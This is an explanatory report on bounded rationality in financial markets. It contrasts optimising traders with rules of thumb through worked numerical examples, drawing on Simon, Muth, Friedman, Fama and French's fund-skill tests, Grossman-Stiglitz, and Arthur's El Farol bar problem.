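# Bounded rationality in financial markets: do traders optimise or adapt by rules of thumb?

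## What it means for a trader to optimise or to use rules of thumb

Bounded rationality, an idea from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, is decision making limited by information, time and computing power. In finance it competes with standard models, which assume that every trader judges the odds correctly and then picks the best available trade. Economists have debated the two approaches especially intensely since the 1980s. The debate matters because it bears on whether a share's price is a good guide to its worth and on what causes bubbles and crashes.

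### Three ways to fall short of optimising

An optimising trader starts with correct beliefs about how the world works and uses all available information to update them by Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for adjusting a belief when evidence arrives. The trader then chooses the best available trade given the updated beliefs.

Economists often define optimising by two requirements. *Psychology-based Models of Asset Prices and Trading Volume* (Barberis, 2018) lists updating beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule and choosing by expected utility, which means taking the action whose outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, bring the most satisfaction. *Heterogeneous Agent Models in Economics and Finance* (Hommes, 2005) pairs optimal decision rules with rational expectations, which are forecasts with no systematic errors, given the available information and the way the market actually sets prices.

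Suppose half the firms in an industry are sound and half are weak. Sound firms publish a good quarterly report 80% of the time, and weak firms 40%. A share will turn out to be worth 90 if its firm is sound and 60 if it is weak. One firm has just published a good report. Of every 100 firms, 40 are sound and publish a good report, and 20 are weak and publish one, so the chance that this firm is sound is 40 in 60, or two thirds. Its shares are therefore worth 80 on average. Leaving risk aside, an optimising trader who owns one would accept an offer of 82.

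Ann thinks, wrongly, that 80% of firms in the industry are sound. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, puts the probability that this firm is sound at 89%, values the share at about 87 and buys at 82. Ben knows that half the firms are sound, but he confuses how often sound firms report well with how often a good report comes from a sound firm. He puts the probability at 80%, values the share at 84 and also buys. Carla works out the correct value of 80 and knows that 82 is a good price to sell at, but she paid 88 and refuses to sell at a loss. Ann starts with the wrong belief, Ben revises his belief wrongly and Carla makes the wrong choice, but each does everything else correctly.

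Further reports would pull Ann towards the truth, unless she had initially given it a probability of zero, in which case no evidence could change her mind. Bayes' rule determines how she updates a belief, but not which belief she starts with. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue in *Rationality of Belief* that following the Bayesian approach is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding rational beliefs, and the lack of a rule for starting beliefs is one reason to accept that it is not sufficient. The claim that it is not necessary is more contentious. It is most plausible where nobody has grounds for any particular odds, such as on the break-up of a currency union, and where admitting this may be more sensible than making up a number.

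An observer who sees only that Ann and Ben bought at 82 cannot tell which of them made a bad forecast and which made a bad trade given their forecast. Researchers therefore try to observe forecasts and trades separately. For example, Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz set up an experimental market to find out whether bubbles arise because people forecast badly or because they choose badly given their forecasts.

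### Simon's alternative

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected mainly to the amount of calculation that standard economic theory demands. A rational chooser must attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently and know the probability of each outcome. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this in any complex situation. In chess, for example, a middle-game position has about 10^24 legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight for each player. Simon cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 by looking only for a clearly won position instead of the best move.

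His other example, the sale of a house, is closer to trading. The seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon borrowed the psychologists' term "aspiration level" for this threshold, and later named the procedure satisficing. ("Bounded rationality" is also a later phrase; in 1955 he wrote of "limited" rationality.)

Simon derived the optimal policy in an appendix. The seller's lowest acceptable price today should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and acting optimally from tomorrow on. Suppose there are three days, with one offer a day, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000. On the last day the seller must take whatever is offered, which averages $16,000. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse anything below $16,000, which gives an expected price of $16,667 from that day on. So on the first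 day the seller should accept only $18,000. This policy brings in $17,111 on average, while satisficing with a fixed threshold of $15,000 brings in $16,889, about 1.3% less.

The optimal policy, however, requires nearly complete knowledge of what offers are likely on every later day. The satisficer needs to know much less, though a badly chosen threshold is expensive: a seller who held out for $19,000 would have to take whatever was offered on the last day. Simon's answer was that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory offers are easy to find and fall when they are not, so a seller can start with a high threshold and lower it if offers fall short, without calculating any probabilities.

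Simon argued that a satisficer is not simply an optimiser who counts the costs of searching and thinking. He granted that if people knew those costs, one could work out exactly how long they ought to keep looking, but his central claim was that in general they do not know them.

### A heuristic is not the same as a mistake

A heuristic is a simple rule for forecasting or choosing that uses only part of the available information. Whether it leads to a mistake depends on the setting. The rule "tomorrow's price will be the same as today's" ignores nearly everything known about a company, yet if daily price changes are unpredictable, no other forecast is more accurate on average. An ice-cream maker who used the same rule to forecast the price of raw milk, which may rise and fall with the seasons, could make an error in the same direction at the same time each year.

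Psychologists disagree about how well rules of thumb usually work. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments in the 1970s did most to bring heuristics into economics, stressed the systematic errors that heuristics produce. Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators reply that ignoring information can improve a forecast, because a complicated rule fitted to limited data fits chance patterns as well as real ones. For example, if a share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20%, its ten-year average has a standard error of about six percentage points, which can easily be much larger than the true difference between two shares. An investor who ignores past averages and expects the same return from both shares may well forecast better than one who uses them.

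A trader who uses a heuristic does not necessarily lose by it, and showing that traders use simple rules does not by itself show that prices are wrong. Hommes concedes a weakness in the heuristic view, which is that there are many possible simple rules but only one way to be fully rational, so a theorist free to choose the rule can explain almost anything. His remedy is to select among the rules by their past performance.

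### From forecasts to prices

This report uses a small market model throughout to show how forecasts affect prices. Hommes presents it in the form that he and William Brock introduced in 1998. Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans used the same equation to run laboratory markets in *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments* (2019).

A trader can put money in a safe asset that pays interest at rate r per period, or buy a share that pays a dividend. Buying the share at price p means giving up (1 + r)p next period. In return the trader gets next period's price, which they forecast to be F, plus an expected dividend y. The expected gain per share is F + y − (1 + r)p. A trader with z shares expects z times that gain, and bears a risk with variance z²σ², where σ² is the variance of the gain on one share. If a measures how much the trader dislikes risk, the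 trader maximises the expected gain minus (a/2)z²σ². Each further share adds the same expected gain but more risk than the one before, and the two balance at

z = (F + y − (1 + r)p) / (aσ²)

This is the trader's demand. Setting average demand equal to the supply of shares per trader, S, and solving for the price gives

p = (average forecast + y − aσ²S) / (1 + r)

The term aσ²S is the risk premium, the discount that traders require for holding risky shares. Where it is negligible, it drops out. (Hommes sets S to zero, so that every share one trader owns is a share that another has sold short, betting on a fall.) What remains is

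p = (average forecast of next price + expected dividend) / (1 + r)

Every trader in this model makes the best choice given their beliefs, at least when looking one period ahead, so any mispricing must come from their forecasts. Wealth does not appear in the demand formula, so a trader who has lost heavily moves the price as much as one who has grown rich. Studying whether bad traders run out of money requires a different model.

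Suppose r is 0.05 and the expected dividend is 3. If all traders forecast a price of 60, the price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60, so the forecast is correct. Sixty is also the fundamental value, which is the sum of expected future dividends discounted to today. Next period's dividend is worth 2.86 now, the one after it 2.72, and the infinite series adds up to 3/0.05 = 60.

If everyone forecasts 70, the price is 73/1.05, or about 69.5. If they keep forecasting 70, they miss by only half a point each period, although the price is almost ten points above fundamental value. Higher forecasts raise the actual price, here by about 95 cents for every dollar, which economists call positive feedback. Under negative feedback, higher forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect high wheat prices plant more wheat. The half-point errors under positive feedback give traders little to learn from. Hommes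 and colleagues also added random disturbances of roughly half a point to the prices in their markets, enough to hide a miss of that size for some time. If traders forecast that the last price will repeat, the gap to fundamental value does close, but it takes about fourteen periods to halve.

Even perfect forecasts do not guarantee a price of 60. Suppose everyone forecasts that next period's price will be 70.5. Adding the dividend of 3 and discounting at 5% gives a price today of 70. If next period everyone forecasts 71.025, the price will be 70.5, as they expected. The gap between the price and 60 grows by 5% a period, even though every forecast is correct. Theorists call this a rational bubble, and they usually rule it out with an extra assumption that the price cannot keep growing faster than dividends in this way forever.

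In a third calculation, half the traders forecast 70 in every period, and the other half have rational expectations and know what the first half forecast. The rational traders forecast 69.1, because the average forecast is then about 69.5, which gives a price of 72.5/1.05, or 69.1. If the second half were instead fundamentalists, who expect the price to return to its fundamental value, they would forecast 60 and the price would be 64.8. Their forecast would be wrong even though they were right about the dividends. Having rational expectations in a mixed market therefore requires knowing what everybody else believes, which Hommes considers highly unrealistic.

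### What the models have to explain

Researchers judge these models partly by whether they reproduce a handful of patterns that turn up in market after market.

Returns, the percentage changes in price, are hard to predict from past returns. Cont (2005), in *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets*, reports that the correlation between successive returns is close to zero at intervals longer than about twenty minutes. Returns are somewhat predictable over years. Barberis reports that when American share prices are high relative to dividends, later returns tend to be low.

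He treats this as the same phenomenon as excess volatility, meaning that prices move more than changes in expected dividends can explain if the discount rate is constant. In the model above, a rise in the expected dividend from 3 to 3.15 justifies a rise in price from 60 to 63, so a rise to 80 on the same news would be excessive. Robert Shiller's 1981 test made the pattern famous. Traders could still be optimising, because the discount rate can vary. Economists who model traders as optimisers explain the swings by changes in risk or in investors' willingness to bear it.

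Extreme returns are also far more common than under a normal distribution (the bell curve), a pattern statisticians call fat tails. If daily returns followed the bell curve, a move of five standard deviations would occur about once in 7,000 years of trading. The usual measure of fat tails is excess kurtosis, which is zero for the bell curve and rises with the weight of extreme days. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a typical range of 3 to 10 for daily returns. Extreme returns also tend to occur close together, which is called volatility clustering. Cont quotes the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's observation that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign". Yesterday's jump doesn't help predict today's direction, but it makes another big move more likely, and this effect fades only over weeks.

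The volume of trading is also hard to explain if all traders are rational. A release from the Bank for International Settlements is titled *Global FX trading hits $9.6 trillion per day in April 2025* (2025). For American shares, Bloomberg's *US Stock Turnover Tops $1 Trillion a Day Amid Trading Surge* (2026) reported a daily average of $1.03 trillion in January 2026, about 50% more than a year before. If all traders are rational, and all know that all are, an offer to sell is bad news about the asset, and nobody should accept it. Hommes cites these "no-trade theorems" as a reason to believe that traders hold different expectations. In the pricing model, too, nobody trades if the supply of shares is zero and all forecasts are identical, because demand is then zero.

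### Three positions and five kinds of evidence

Some economists hold that markets behave as if optimising traders set the prices, whether or not individual traders actually optimise. Their opponents hold that traders rely on heuristics, keeping those that have worked and dropping those that have failed, as in W. Brian Arthur's account of inductive reasoning. Economists in between model traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose well, but who begin poorly informed and have to learn.

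The evidence comes from five sources, which differ in how much they reveal about traders' reasoning. In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the fundamental value and can record every forecast, but the setting is artificial. Surveys record what real investors say they expect, but respondents need not trade on their answers. Brokers' records show what people bought and sold but not why. The fourth source is the performance of traders who use poor rules, which matters because those rules may hardly affect prices if the traders lose their money quickly. Price data are the most plentiful evidence and the hardest to interpret, because a price reflects only the average forecast. In the model, an average of 65 could come from traders who all agree or from a market split evenly between forecasts of 60 and 70.

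## The view that markets behave as if traders optimise

Economists who model prices with optimising traders rarely believe that real traders optimise. They argue that prices are much the same as if everyone optimised, because others can profit from systematic forecasting errors, traders who forecast badly lose their money, and independent errors cancel out. They also argue that a theory of prices should be judged by how well it predicts prices, regardless of how traders think.

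### Systematic errors leave profits for others

Simon thought that economic theory credited people with too much rationality. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, argued instead that economists' models of change over time "do not assume enough rationality".

Muth's example is a crop that farmers must plant a season before they sell it. Suppose the price is $100 when farmers expect $100, and every extra dollar they expect lowers the actual price by 80 cents, because they plant more. Farmers who expect $120 then receive $84. If they expect $84 the next season, they plant less and the price rises to $112.80. Earlier "cobweb" models explained farm price cycles in roughly this way, with farmers expecting high prices just when low ones were coming. Muth pointed out that anyone who understood the pattern could make money from it, by running a farm or by selling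 forecasts to farmers. If enough people did so, the errors would disappear. Only a forecast of $100, the price the model predicts, leaves no such profit to be made. Muth called forecasts of this kind rational.

His claim was about producers' average forecast, and he did not assume that they solve equations or all agree. He had some evidence for the claim. In one study of agricultural forecasts, the average was considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation, although individual forecasts differed a lot. Pig prices also moved in cycles too long to fit the cobweb models.

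Thomas Sargent describes the theory of efficient markets as one of the earliest applications of this idea. Investors search all available information, including past prices, for shares that will do better than average. They buy those shares, which raises the price until the advantage is gone. The remaining price changes are unpredictable, so today's price, adjusted for dividends and discounting, is the best forecast of tomorrow's.

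But the argument is weaker for shares than for crops. When Muth's farmers expect 120, they are wrong by 36, and a rival who knows better can profit within a season. In the pricing model, if everyone forecasts 70 in every period, a share with a fundamental value of 60 trades at 69.52. A well-informed trader can borrow a share and sell it, earn 3.48 in interest on the proceeds, pay the dividend of 3 to the lender and buy the share back at the same price. The gain is 48 cents, or 0.7% of the price, although the share is priced 16% above its fundamental value. If the others raise their forecast to 80 before the trader buys the share back, the price rises to 79.05 and the trader loses about 9.

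### Acting as if

Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, over which economists still disagree, responds to the objection that nobody really makes these calculations. Friedman wrote that an expert billiard player plays as if he knew the mathematical formulas for the best line of travel and could apply them instantly. The player doesn't do this, but a theory that assumes he does will predict his shots very well, because he would not be an expert if he could not somehow reach the same result. Friedman did not consider the false assumption a defect, because he judged a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose in hand and more accurate than those of its rivals.

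On this view, it does not matter that a fund manager buys on a hunch. A critic has to find a prediction about prices that fails, and then a theory that predicts better. Friedman accepted evidence about how people decide, but only as indirect support, which counts for more the closer the behaviour is to what the theory is meant to explain.

Friedman's defence applies only where experience has shown that the theory works, a condition its users sometimes forget. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. The billiard player has had years of practice and sees within seconds whether each shot has gone in. Traders who all forecast 70 get no such training, because they miss by only half a point a period. The billiard example therefore does not show whether the theory works for shares, and Friedman needed some other mechanism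 that would push markets towards the optimising result.

### Bad forecasters lose their money

He proposed selection as the mechanism. A business may set its prices by habit or at random, but if its choices happen to match those of a well-informed profit-maximiser, it will prosper and grow. Otherwise it will lose resources and eventually need outside money to survive.

In another work of 1953, Friedman made a similar argument about speculators. If a price swings between 50 and 70, a speculator who buys at 50 and sells at 70 makes 20 and narrows the swing, because the buying raises the low price and the selling lowers the high one. To widen the swing, a speculator must buy at 70 and sell at 50, losing 20. Friedman therefore wrote that claiming speculation destabilises prices is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money".

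Critics have attacked both versions. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, objects that competition will drive out producers with poor forecasts only if good forecasts are not too costly or difficult to make. When good forecasts cost more than they bring in, producers who use crude rules survive. Jeremy Stein showed that speculation can destabilise prices even when every trader is rational and makes the best use of the information available. New speculators can make prices less informative for existing traders, who then respond less well to them. Ljungqvist (1993), in *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, found one example in which Friedman's claim about currencies fails and another, with temporary monetary shocks, in which it holds. The claim is therefore not logically necessary, and economists have since tested it in formal models and in data on who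 survives.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose each of N traders forecasts the correct price plus an error, and that the errors average zero with variance s². The market price depends on the average forecast. The variance of an average is the sum of the N variances, plus the covariance of every ordered pair of traders, all divided by N². If the errors are independent the covariances are zero, which leaves

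variance of the average error = N × s² / N² = s² / N

If individual forecast errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10, the error in the average forecast has a standard deviation of 1 with 100 traders and 0.1 with 10,000. The price in such a market is therefore nearly right, even though hardly anyone forecasts well.

Now let the errors of any two traders have a correlation of ρ. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρs², so

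variance of the average error = s² / N + ρs² × (N − 1) / N

As N grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρs². With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is 4.6 for 100 traders and 4.5 for 10,000, and adding more traders cannot bring it below 4.47. Muth recognised this problem and claimed only that individual errors have a negligible effect if they are not strongly correlated. Heuristics are a likely source of correlation. Trend followers who have watched the same price rise will all err in the same direction, and so will people who have read the same newspaper.

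Cancellation also requires that pessimists can act on their beliefs. If half the traders forecast 50 and half 70, the price in the model is 60, because the pessimists sell borrowed shares to the optimists. If the pessimists cannot borrow shares, they stay out and the optimists own the whole supply. The price is then 69.5, with a negligible risk premium.

### Fund managers against luck

If systematic errors leave profits to be taken, professional investors should be taking them. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Luck versus Skill*, explain why professional investors' results test the theory. If prices already reflect public information, a manager who uses it cannot earn more than the normal reward for the risk taken. The comparison has to allow for risk because a fund can raise its average return without skill by borrowing to buy more shares.

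Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 actively managed American share funds from January 1984 to September 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha, the average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with the same exposure to the market, to small companies and to shares that are cheap relative to their accounting value. The funds' combined assets had an alpha of 0.13% a year before fees, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and −0.81% after fees.

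Even if the average alpha is near zero, some managers may be skilled, and among 3,000 funds a few will do very well by luck. To measure the effect of luck, Fama and French subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns to simulate funds with a true alpha of exactly zero. They then drew 273 months at random with replacement, estimated every fund's alpha again, and repeated this 10,000 times. They ranked funds by t-statistic, which is alpha divided by its standard error, because a high alpha over a short and volatile period is weak evidence of skill.

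| Position among the funds | Luck alone | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, only the top 1% or 2% of funds did as well as they would have if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Before fees, both the best and worst funds had more extreme returns than luck would explain. Fama and French estimate that true alphas before fees have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, which means roughly one manager in six adds more than 1.25% a year. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, they expect a set of low-cost index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

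Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested how well this method detects skill, using data in which they knew which funds had it. In one trial they gave 9 of 186 funds real skill, worth about 4.5% a year, and five years of returns. At a threshold that should produce 5% false alarms, Fama and French's method detected the skill at most 7% of the time. Funds with short histories sometimes produced enormous t-statistics by chance in the simulations, which made luck look more powerful than it was. Restricting the test to funds with complete records raised the detection rate to only about 12%. A rival method, with which Kosowski and colleagues had found many skilled funds in 2006, had the opposite problem and reported skill in 13% to 25% of trials in which no fund had any. With corrected methods, Harvey and Liu found evidence of outperformance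 somewhere between the results of the two earlier methods.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimated in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* that 75% of funds had an alpha of zero after fees. They found a significant share of skilled funds before 1996 and almost none by 2006.

All this makes it hard to argue that prices contain large, easily exploited errors, but it doesn't show that prices are right. Fama and French point out that active investors as a group must earn the market return before costs, since together with passive investors they own the whole market. This would hold however foolish they were, so the gap between good and bad funds is informative but the average is not. In the pricing model, a large error could survive because a fund that knew the share at 69.52 was worth 60 would earn only 0.7% a period by betting against it. If a period is a year, that is less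 than the roughly 1% these funds charged.

The funds in Fama and French's sample held about $850 billion on average, so an alpha of −0.81% cost investors nearly $7 billion a year. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green had proposed an optimising explanation for weak fund returns, in which investors put money into a skilled manager's fund until it is too large to beat the market after costs. Alpha after fees should then be zero. Barras and colleagues consider their estimate that 75% of funds have zero alpha consistent with this explanation, while Fama and French reject it because the funds' combined alpha is clearly negative. On Fama and French's figures, many customers were not optimising, even though the market was hard to beat.

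### Trading rules against costs

Technical trading rules are heuristics that use only past prices, such as "hold shares while the price is above its average over the last 50 days". If markets behave as if traders optimise, these rules should not make money after costs.

In 1992, William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron tested 26 simple trading rules on the Dow Jones index of American shares from 1897 to 1986. For one family of rules, based on moving averages, the index rose at about 12% a year on days when the rules signalled "buy" and fell at about 7% a year when they signalled "sell". These figures ignore trading costs. They may also reflect data snooping, which means finding patterns by trying many rules on the same data. Testing 26 useless, unrelated rules at the 5% significance level gives a 74% chance that at least one will appear to work. The 26 rules were also not chosen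 at random, since traders remember rules that happened to do well in the past.

Ryan Sullivan, Allan Timmermann and Halbert White corrected for this in 1999. They assembled nearly 8,000 rules and compared the best of them with the best result that many useless rules would produce by chance. The best rule still passed this test in the original period, so snooping alone does not explain what Brock and his colleagues found. But it did not beat the market in the following ten years. Traders may have discovered the pattern and competed it away, as Muth would predict, but one decade is weak evidence.

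Allen and Karjalainen (1999), in *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, used a program to search for trading rules instead of choosing them in advance. It started with 500 random rules, scored each on how far it beat holding the S&P 500 index over five years, and made new rules by combining parts of the better ones. It kept the rule that did best over the next two years, which the researchers then tested on all the later data up to 1995. A hundred runs, spread over ten starting periods, produced 89 rules. After a cost of 0.25% per purchase or sale, the average rule earned about 2% a year less than holding the index, and the average was negative for nine of the ten periods. The data left out dividends, which makes the rules look better relative to the index, because someone who always holds shares collects more dividends.

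The rules did have some power to forecast. For 36 of the 89, returns were significantly higher on days in the market than on days out of it. When Allen and Karjalainen took the best rule from each of eight periods and delayed its trades by one day, the average difference between these returns shrank from 0.07 to 0.02 percentage points. The forecasting power came mostly from a brief tendency of the index to keep moving in the same direction, which was too small to cover trading costs. The rules also kept investors out of the market when it was volatile. Their yearly returns had a standard deviation of 10.0%, against 14.7% for the index, so a cautious investor might have accepted the lower return.

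### Who pays for research?

The theory also has an internal problem, which Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. If prices already reflect all information, nobody can profit from gathering it, so nobody has a reason to gather it and prices cannot come to reflect it.

The share in the earlier example has a two-thirds chance of belonging to a sound firm and being worth 90, and is otherwise worth 60. A trader can find out which it is for 3 a share. If only one trader does so, the price is 80 and that trader makes 10 by buying if the firm is sound or 20 by selling if it is weak, an average of 13.3 before the cost of research. If the price instead jumps to the true value as soon as researchers start trading, everyone else gets the information free and the researchers lose the 3 they paid. Neither situation can last, because more traders would do research in the first and researchers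 would stop in the second.

Grossman and Stiglitz answered that prices reveal information only in part. Random buying and selling by people with other reasons to trade makes it hard to tell why a price has moved. Traders take up research until the profit from it just covers its cost. In the example, that happens when the price moves on average 77.5% of the way to the true value, to 87.75 for a sound firm and 64.50 for a weak one. A researcher then makes 2.25 or 4.50, which averages 3, the cost of the research.

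The paradox rules out perfectly informative prices but not optimising traders, because every trader in this account optimises when choosing whether to do research. It also fits the fund results reasonably well, since some managers beat the market before fees and fees absorb most of the gain. But someone has to lose for others to gain, so the account depends on a steady supply of people who trade for reasons other than information.

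### Why trade at all?

That supply matters even more for the no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982. Suppose that traders begin with the same beliefs, have already made every exchange that suits their needs, and all know one another to be rational. Milgrom and Stokey showed that if some of them then learn something privately, this cannot lead to a trade that benefits anyone.

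Suppose the owner of the share above has done the research and offers it for 80. An owner who knew that the firm was sound would not sell for less than 90, so the buyer can infer that the firm is weak and should pay no more than 60. The same reasoning applies to any offer between 60 and 90.

Defenders of optimising traders reply that people also sell shares to buy houses, and buy them to save for old age or to offset other risks. Suppose two-thirds of firms are sound, with shares worth 90, and the rest are weak, with shares worth 60. If half the owners need cash and sell regardless, while the other half know the truth and sell only if the firm is weak, then half the shares on offer are those of sound firms. A buyer can reasonably pay 75. Owners who need cash lose 5 a share on average, and informed sellers gain 15 on each weak share, which pays for their research.

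This explains why people trade, but not so easily why they trade so much. Sellers who lose on average have good reason to trade seldom, yet the turnover of American shares is huge and growing fast. Part of that turnover is dealers passing the same shares along, and some of the growth comes from higher share prices, but the need for cash and insurance surely grew much more slowly. The different expectations that Hommes proposes would explain heavy trading much more easily. But when two traders disagree, at most one can have the probabilities right, so at least one is not fully optimising.

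## The view that traders reason inductively

Disagreement among traders would explain heavy trading, but it also makes it hard to say what a rational forecast is. In the 1990s the economist W. Brian Arthur, of the Santa Fe Institute, argued that when traders disagree, even unlimited intelligence does not let them deduce the right forecast. In his theory, they have to guess, test their guesses against the market and keep the ones that work.

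### Forecasting other people's forecasts

A share's price today depends on forecasts of tomorrow's price, which will depend on forecasts of the price the day after. Traders can resolve this regress if they are all alike. *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) explains that the standard solution requires traders to draw the same conclusions about dividends from the same information, reason perfectly and know how the market sets the price. They must also all know that this is true of everyone. Each trader can then replace tomorrow's price with the discounted value of the following day's price and dividend, and repeat the step indefinitely to reach the fundamental value. With a dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5%, that value is 60.

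Suppose a company whose dividend has averaged 3 for years pays 3.30. Half the traders think the increase is temporary and still expect 3, which makes the share worth 60. The other half think it will last, which makes the share worth 66. The company's record supports either view. Next period's price depends on the average expected dividend, which is 3.15, and on the average forecast of the price one period later. If everybody expects all traders to share the optimists' view by then, that forecast is 66 and the price is 69.15/1.05, or 65.86. If everybody expects all traders to share the pessimists' view, the forecast is 60 and the price is 63.15/1.05, or 60.14. Dividend forecasts are the same in both cases, so the prices differ only because traders have different expectations about what other traders will believe.

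A trader who wants to forecast the price must therefore forecast what others will think that others will think, and so on. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 of anticipating "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Arthur and colleagues argue that no data can settle this, because there are many defensible ways to forecast from the same figures and no trader can observe which of them the others use. Prices could then swing suddenly, since a trader who merely suspects that others expect a rise has reason to expect one too. Simon objected that people cannot do the calculations, whereas Arthur argues that there is no calculation to do.

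Differences between traders are not enough to produce this result. In Grossman and Stiglitz's account of research, some traders know a firm's true value and others do not, yet everyone can work out what to do, because everyone knows how many have done the research and how the price responds. Arthur's argument must also assume that traders do not know how beliefs are spread across the market, which is surely closer to the truth. Nor does his argument refute Muth's position, since Muth never claimed that farmers deduce the right price.

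Theories in which fully rational traders exploit irrational ones are more open to objection, because the rational traders have to know what the others forecast. Arthur and colleagues point out that if the others can learn at all, they will eventually change their forecasts, and the rational traders will have to guess again.

### A right answer that is too hard to compute

A more recent criticism of rational expectations, which concerns the whole economy and not just share prices, is that they require too much computation. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, gives the example of someone forecasting interest rates before taking out a mortgage. In models where households differ, the interest rate depends on how much everyone saves, which depends on who holds the wealth. A borrower with rational expectations must therefore forecast the entire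 distribution of income and wealth, and know how every kind of household will respond to events. Approximating that distribution on a computer can take 100,000 numbers. Economists can solve the resulting problem, which mathematicians have nicknamed the "Monster equation", only with great difficulty, if at all. Moll finds it implausible that households solve it.

Better computers would weaken Moll's argument but not Arthur's, because the problem Moll's borrower faces has a right answer and the one Arthur's traders face does not. Moll's argument is also more open to Friedman's reply about the billiard player, because someone may forecast interest rates well without solving the problem. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found in 1998 that in one economy of this kind, a forecast based on little more than average wealth was almost perfectly accurate. Moll replies that people do not forecast average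 wealth either.

Moll proposes that models have people forecast prices directly, using a rule that makes the model easier to solve, agrees with the evidence on what people expect, and changes when the economy changes. The first requirement rules out theories in which people start with the rational forecast and then exaggerate or dampen it, because they would have to solve the Monster equation to get that forecast. Moll keeps the assumption that people choose well given their forecasts, as the pricing model does.

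### The bar problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, drew on psychology to describe how people reason inductively when deduction fails. A chess player looks for a familiar pattern, forms one or more hypotheses about the opponent's plan, works out a few moves based on the most plausible one, and drops it if the opponent does something else. People keep a hypothesis because it has worked, without knowing whether it is correct, and give it up only after it has failed repeatedly. In a market, each trader's hypothesis also has to work in conditions that other traders' hypotheses create.

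He illustrated the idea with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursdays. Each week a hundred people decide whether to go, without consulting one another and knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, so people go if they expect fewer than 60 and stay at home if they expect more. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if all expect 30, all 100 turn up.

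Arthur wrote several dozen forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", copied them many times and gave each person a random set of, say, 6 or 12. Everything after that is deterministic. Each week, everyone acts on whichever of their own rules has been most accurate so far. Their decisions determine the attendance, which everyone then uses to rescore all their rules, including those they did not use.

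Arthur's own illustration includes these nine weeks of attendance: 67, 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Dora's rules are "the same as last week" and "the same as five weeks ago". Over the last four weeks they missed by 24.75 and 19.25 people on average, so she uses the second, which predicts 76, and stays at home. Emil's rules are "the same as two weeks ago" and "100 minus last week". They missed by 16 and 21.25, so he uses the first, which predicts 22, and goes. If 65 people come, Emil finds the bar too crowded, and his other rule would have been exactly right. Its average error over the latest four weeks is now 17.25, against 25.5 for the rule he used, so he switches to it, while Dora keeps using the same rule.

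Attendance in Arthur's simulations kept fluctuating, but its average always converged to 60. On average 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60% forecast fewer, though the rules in each group kept changing. The average corrected itself. If 70% of the forecasts were above 60 for a while, only 30 people would come, which would discredit those forecasts and favour rules that predicted about 30. Regular cycles also soon vanished, because people who expected a crowd every third week stayed at home that week.

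### Coin tosses as a benchmark

These results are less remarkable than they look. Zambrano (2004) points out in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities* that the 60/40 split and the average of 60 are the same finding, because the people who go are those who forecast fewer than 60. The average also requires no learning. Challet, Marsili and Ottino note in *Shedding light on El Farol* that a forecast drawn at random from 0 to 100 will be below 60 about 60% of the time, so people who chose blindly among all possible rules would also fill the bar to about 60. They regard the size of the swings as the real test, because a bar with 30 people one week and 90 the next is half empty and then overcrowded, even though it averages 60.

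Arthur mentioned a benchmark. If everyone forecasts above 60 with probability 0.4 and below it with probability 0.6, nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. Attendance at the bar then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9. Zambrano ran Arthur's program, in which simulated agents learn from experience, for 10,000 weeks and found a mean of 59.07 and a standard deviation of 12.8, more than two and a half times what random choice with those probabilities would produce.

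The swings also followed a pattern. Attendance crossed its median 7,901 times, compared with about 5,000 expected if the weeks were in random order. A newcomer who went after each crowded week and stayed at home after each quiet one would have chosen correctly nearly four times in five. Arthur's agents probably missed this pattern because he scored their forecasting rules by the size of the errors. Challet and colleagues observe that if 59 people come, a forecast of 61 is nearly perfect but keeps an agent away from a good evening, while a forecast of 5 is far off but leads to the right decision.

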